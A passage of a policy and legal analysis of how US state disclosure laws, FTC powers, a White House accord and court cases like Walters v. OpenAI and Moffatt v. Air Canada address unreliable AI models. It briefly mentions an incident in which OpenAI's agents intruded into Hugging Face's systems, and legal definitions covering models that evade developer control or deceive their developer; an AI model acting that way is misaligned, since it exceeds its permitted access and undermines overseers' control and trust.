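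| Protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers | Yes | No |

New York's new office can also write detailed rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It might use these powers to ask for more evidence about how models fail, but only to implement a law about catastrophic risk.

### Why ordinary unreliability falls outside these laws

Both states define a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

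The hypothetical hiring tool that makes 600 extra mistakes a month after a model update falls far short of this threshold. Even a deadly malfunction might not qualify. Suppose a model drops the word "not" from an order not to switch off a power line, and 60 hospital patients die in the blackout. The model has not helped anyone build a weapon or escaped anyone's control. It has also not clearly done anything that would be murder or assault if a person did it, because a careless omission is not normally either crime. SB 53's opening findings mention malfunctions as a source of catastrophic risk, but the examples that follow are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

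The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and injury or death after somebody steals or alters a model's parameters or after a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a chatbot misreads a medicine label and tells someone to take a fatal dose, its developer would probably not have to report the death in California. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider of a model with systemic risk would have ten days to report it.

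The transparency report must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but not its error rate or how much its answers vary. A developer could publish a complete report on a faulty update without revealing the fault. A server bug like those at Anthropic in 2025 might not require a report at all, because the developer has not modified the model.

### Reports that never arrive

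Supporters of disclosure laws see them as a way to learn what further rules are needed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may be ineffective, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own precautions while requiring them to disclose evidence that the government can check.

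That argument depends on the evidence reaching the government, and the reporting of incidents started poorly in 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

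Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, identify a circular problem in the three states' laws. Officials need details to judge whether a model deceived its developer and whether it increased catastrophic risk, but the developer has to report those details only if both are true. They propose a short report whenever an event is unexpected, shows advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or reveals a failure of safety or security. This would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but it would not cover a gradual decline in how well a model reads CVs, which is neither dangerous in their sense nor very surprising.

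Officials also have few ways to check what companies publish. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the intrusion (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

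### The federal position on state laws

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws but has not overridden them. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law. In March 2026, Cooley advised developers to keep complying with both states' laws until Congress or a court intervenes.

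Congress had still not overridden state AI laws in December 2026. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but that nobody has formally introduced it. That description fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act but not a general ban on misleading advertising, so a state could probably still act against a company that exaggerated its model's reliability.

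### An advertised error rate of 1 in 100,000

In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled allegations of inaccurate advertising with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for summarising patients' records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

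If the advertised rate applied to each summary, the hospitals would have received no more than about 54 with a severe error:

5,400,000 × 1/100,000 = 54

At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the number would be 5,400. A hospital would have had trouble telling these rates apart. If it checked 1,000 summaries by hand, it would have a 37% chance of finding no severe error even at the higher rate. To support the advertised figure with 95% confidence, somebody would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours.

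The Texas Attorney General concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the software's accuracy and safety. The allegation relied on the state's consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The company denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The two sides settled, so no court decided who was right.

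The settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly in its advertising what its accuracy metrics mean (Manatt, *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*) or to have an outside auditor substantiate its claims (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). The company also agreed to tell customers about harmful uses of its products. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces can ask the state to end it after one. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but the settlement imposed none.

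The settlement probably makes other companies more careful about precise claims, but it may also encourage them to make none. If Pieces had advertised "helpful summaries" without an error rate, Texas would have had a much weaker case, even if the software had made the same mistakes. Article 15 of the EU AI Act prevents this omission for high-risk systems by requiring providers to declare an accuracy figure. A law against false statements is much more useful when companies have to publish a figure.

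### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has a similar power under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception depends on what a company told its customers or concealed from them, but a practice can be unfair without a false statement. To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it.

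Unfairness is the closest thing in federal law to a general remedy for an unreliable model. For example, a developer might know that an update had made its chatbot misread the doses on medicine labels, yet keep the chatbot running. Users could hardly avoid an error they could not see. An ordinary decline in quality would be a harder case, because the developer could argue that users benefited from the new version in other ways or could have checked the answers.

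In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The demands, first reported in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), followed that summer's agent incidents. The FTC reportedly sought documents on those incidents, the companies' safeguards and their privacy policies. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

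A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean that a company broke the law. The reported subjects also do not include how often the models give wrong or inconsistent answers. Still, the FTC can obtain internal test results that no customer could demand, and a company that promised more reliability than its own tests showed would then risk enforcement action. The FTC's main weakness is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can order the company to change its conduct and seek penalties if the company disobeys.

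### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred agreements with developers to new regulation, and the vice president praised this approach when the White House announced its latest agreement, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed that agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the president on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary set of commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

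The administration's AI task force met the companies in early December and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Board reviews are also planned for January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

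The Accord revives the outside audits that New York dropped in March, but without a legal penalty for companies that skip them. The standards will determine what the auditors check, but they are due a month after the auditors start work. Auditors could notice a faulty update if the standards require developers to compare each new version of a model with the last. If the standards cover only dangerous capabilities and the security of test environments, a model that misreads half of all dates could still pass.

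A voluntary promise can have some legal force once a company makes it publicly. If a company falsely tells customers that independent auditors have checked its models, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. But a company can withdraw from the Accord or make weaker promises in the future.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights campaigner, sued OpenAI for defamation after a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit. The summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports that a state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial.

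The court's first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT sometimes produces inaccurate information, and Riehl, who never published the accusation, admitted that he had not believed it.

The court also found that Walters had not shown fault. He had not identified what a careful company would have done differently, and the court refused to treat the release of a fallible chatbot as negligence in itself. The court again counted the warnings in OpenAI's favor, this time as evidence of care. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had argued that Walters was a nationally known public figure. The court agreed, which meant that he also had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored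 the risk. Walters acknowledged that he had suffered no actual loss.

Walters had objected to the idea that a company could protect itself with "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers". He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who passes on a rumour while admitting it may be untrue, as quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025).

The comparison is a good one. A general warning applies equally to true and false answers, so readers cannot tell from it which to doubt. If such a warning were always enough to defeat a defamation claim, no chatbot answer that carried one could be defamatory, even though companies sell chatbots partly as a source of information. Also, only Riehl received the warning, while the false accusation was about Walters, who had never agreed to accept the risk of errors.

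Riehl's disbelief is a much stronger reason for the result, because an accusation that its only reader rejects does little damage to anyone's reputation. The outcome might have been different if an employer had believed a similar summary and withdrawn a job offer. The decision came from a trial court in Georgia, so other courts do not have to follow it. Like the Hangzhou court in the case of the invented campus, this court relied on the warnings together with a lack of proven fault and proven loss, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings would have counted alone.

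### When the company using the chatbot pays

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, but the airline did not allow this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

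Air Canada suggested that it was not responsible for its chatbot's answers. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. A warning or link therefore does not always transfer the risk to the user, because it also matters whether a reasonable person would still have relied on the answer.

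Unlike Walters, Moffatt was the airline's customer, believed the chatbot's answer, acted on it and could prove the exact loss. The airline paid the compensation, not the chatbot's developer. If a model provider's update had caused the error, the airline would have had to recover the money under its contract with the supplier, which might cap or exclude the supplier's liability.

Product liability could give injured people a more direct claim against the developer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims over a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in its answers. That line is difficult to draw for unreliable models. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, for example, the error is both the result of a defect and the content of an answer.

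### Whether disclosure and lawsuits can replace an advance duty

This approach has a practical advantage over the EU's, because it already works to some extent. Texas settled with Pieces more than three years before Article 15 will apply to a hiring tool in Europe. A court or a consumer protection agency can act on a false claim without waiting for a technical committee to define robustness. It can also examine what happened instead of guessing which failures will matter.

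Lawsuits deter best when a failure causes a large loss to an identifiable person. They are much weaker when a fault costs many people a little. Suppose an update to a chatbot wastes $30 of each customer's time, and it has 100,000 customers (all these numbers are invented):

100,000 × $30 = $3,000,000

If one customer in a thousand sues and wins, the developer pays $3,000. A test that would have caught the fault costs $200,000. The public would have gained 15 times the cost of the test, but the developer saves money by skipping it. Customers could combine their claims in a class action, but many consumer contracts require individual arbitration. Competition adds some pressure, because annoyed customers can leave if they notice the fault and a rival does better.

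Disclosure helps only people who can act on it. A hospital that learns how often its software makes errors in summaries can hire someone to check them or choose another supplier. Its patients normally do not choose the software. A rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used AI software, and would struggle to show that it caused the rejection. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to publish ordinary error rates, so patients and applicants would not learn them from disclosures under either law.

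A warning leaves part of the developer's work to the user. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong, and an office worker asks it 20 questions a day. Checking every answer for five minutes would take 100 minutes a day and find an error about every two and a half days. Most people would stop checking, as a company can easily foresee. A useful warning would require engineering work that a line of small print does not, because it would have to identify the particular answers that are likely to be wrong, for example those that changed when the software repeated the question.

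An advance duty could also make lawsuits more effective by giving claimants a standard of care to rely on. Walters lost partly because he could not identify one that OpenAI had failed to meet. If the law required developers to test how often their models invent facts and to use available methods to reduce the rate, a claimant could ask for the test results and compare them with that requirement. American courts often treat a breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, and sometimes as proof. A claimant would still have to show a loss that the law compensates.
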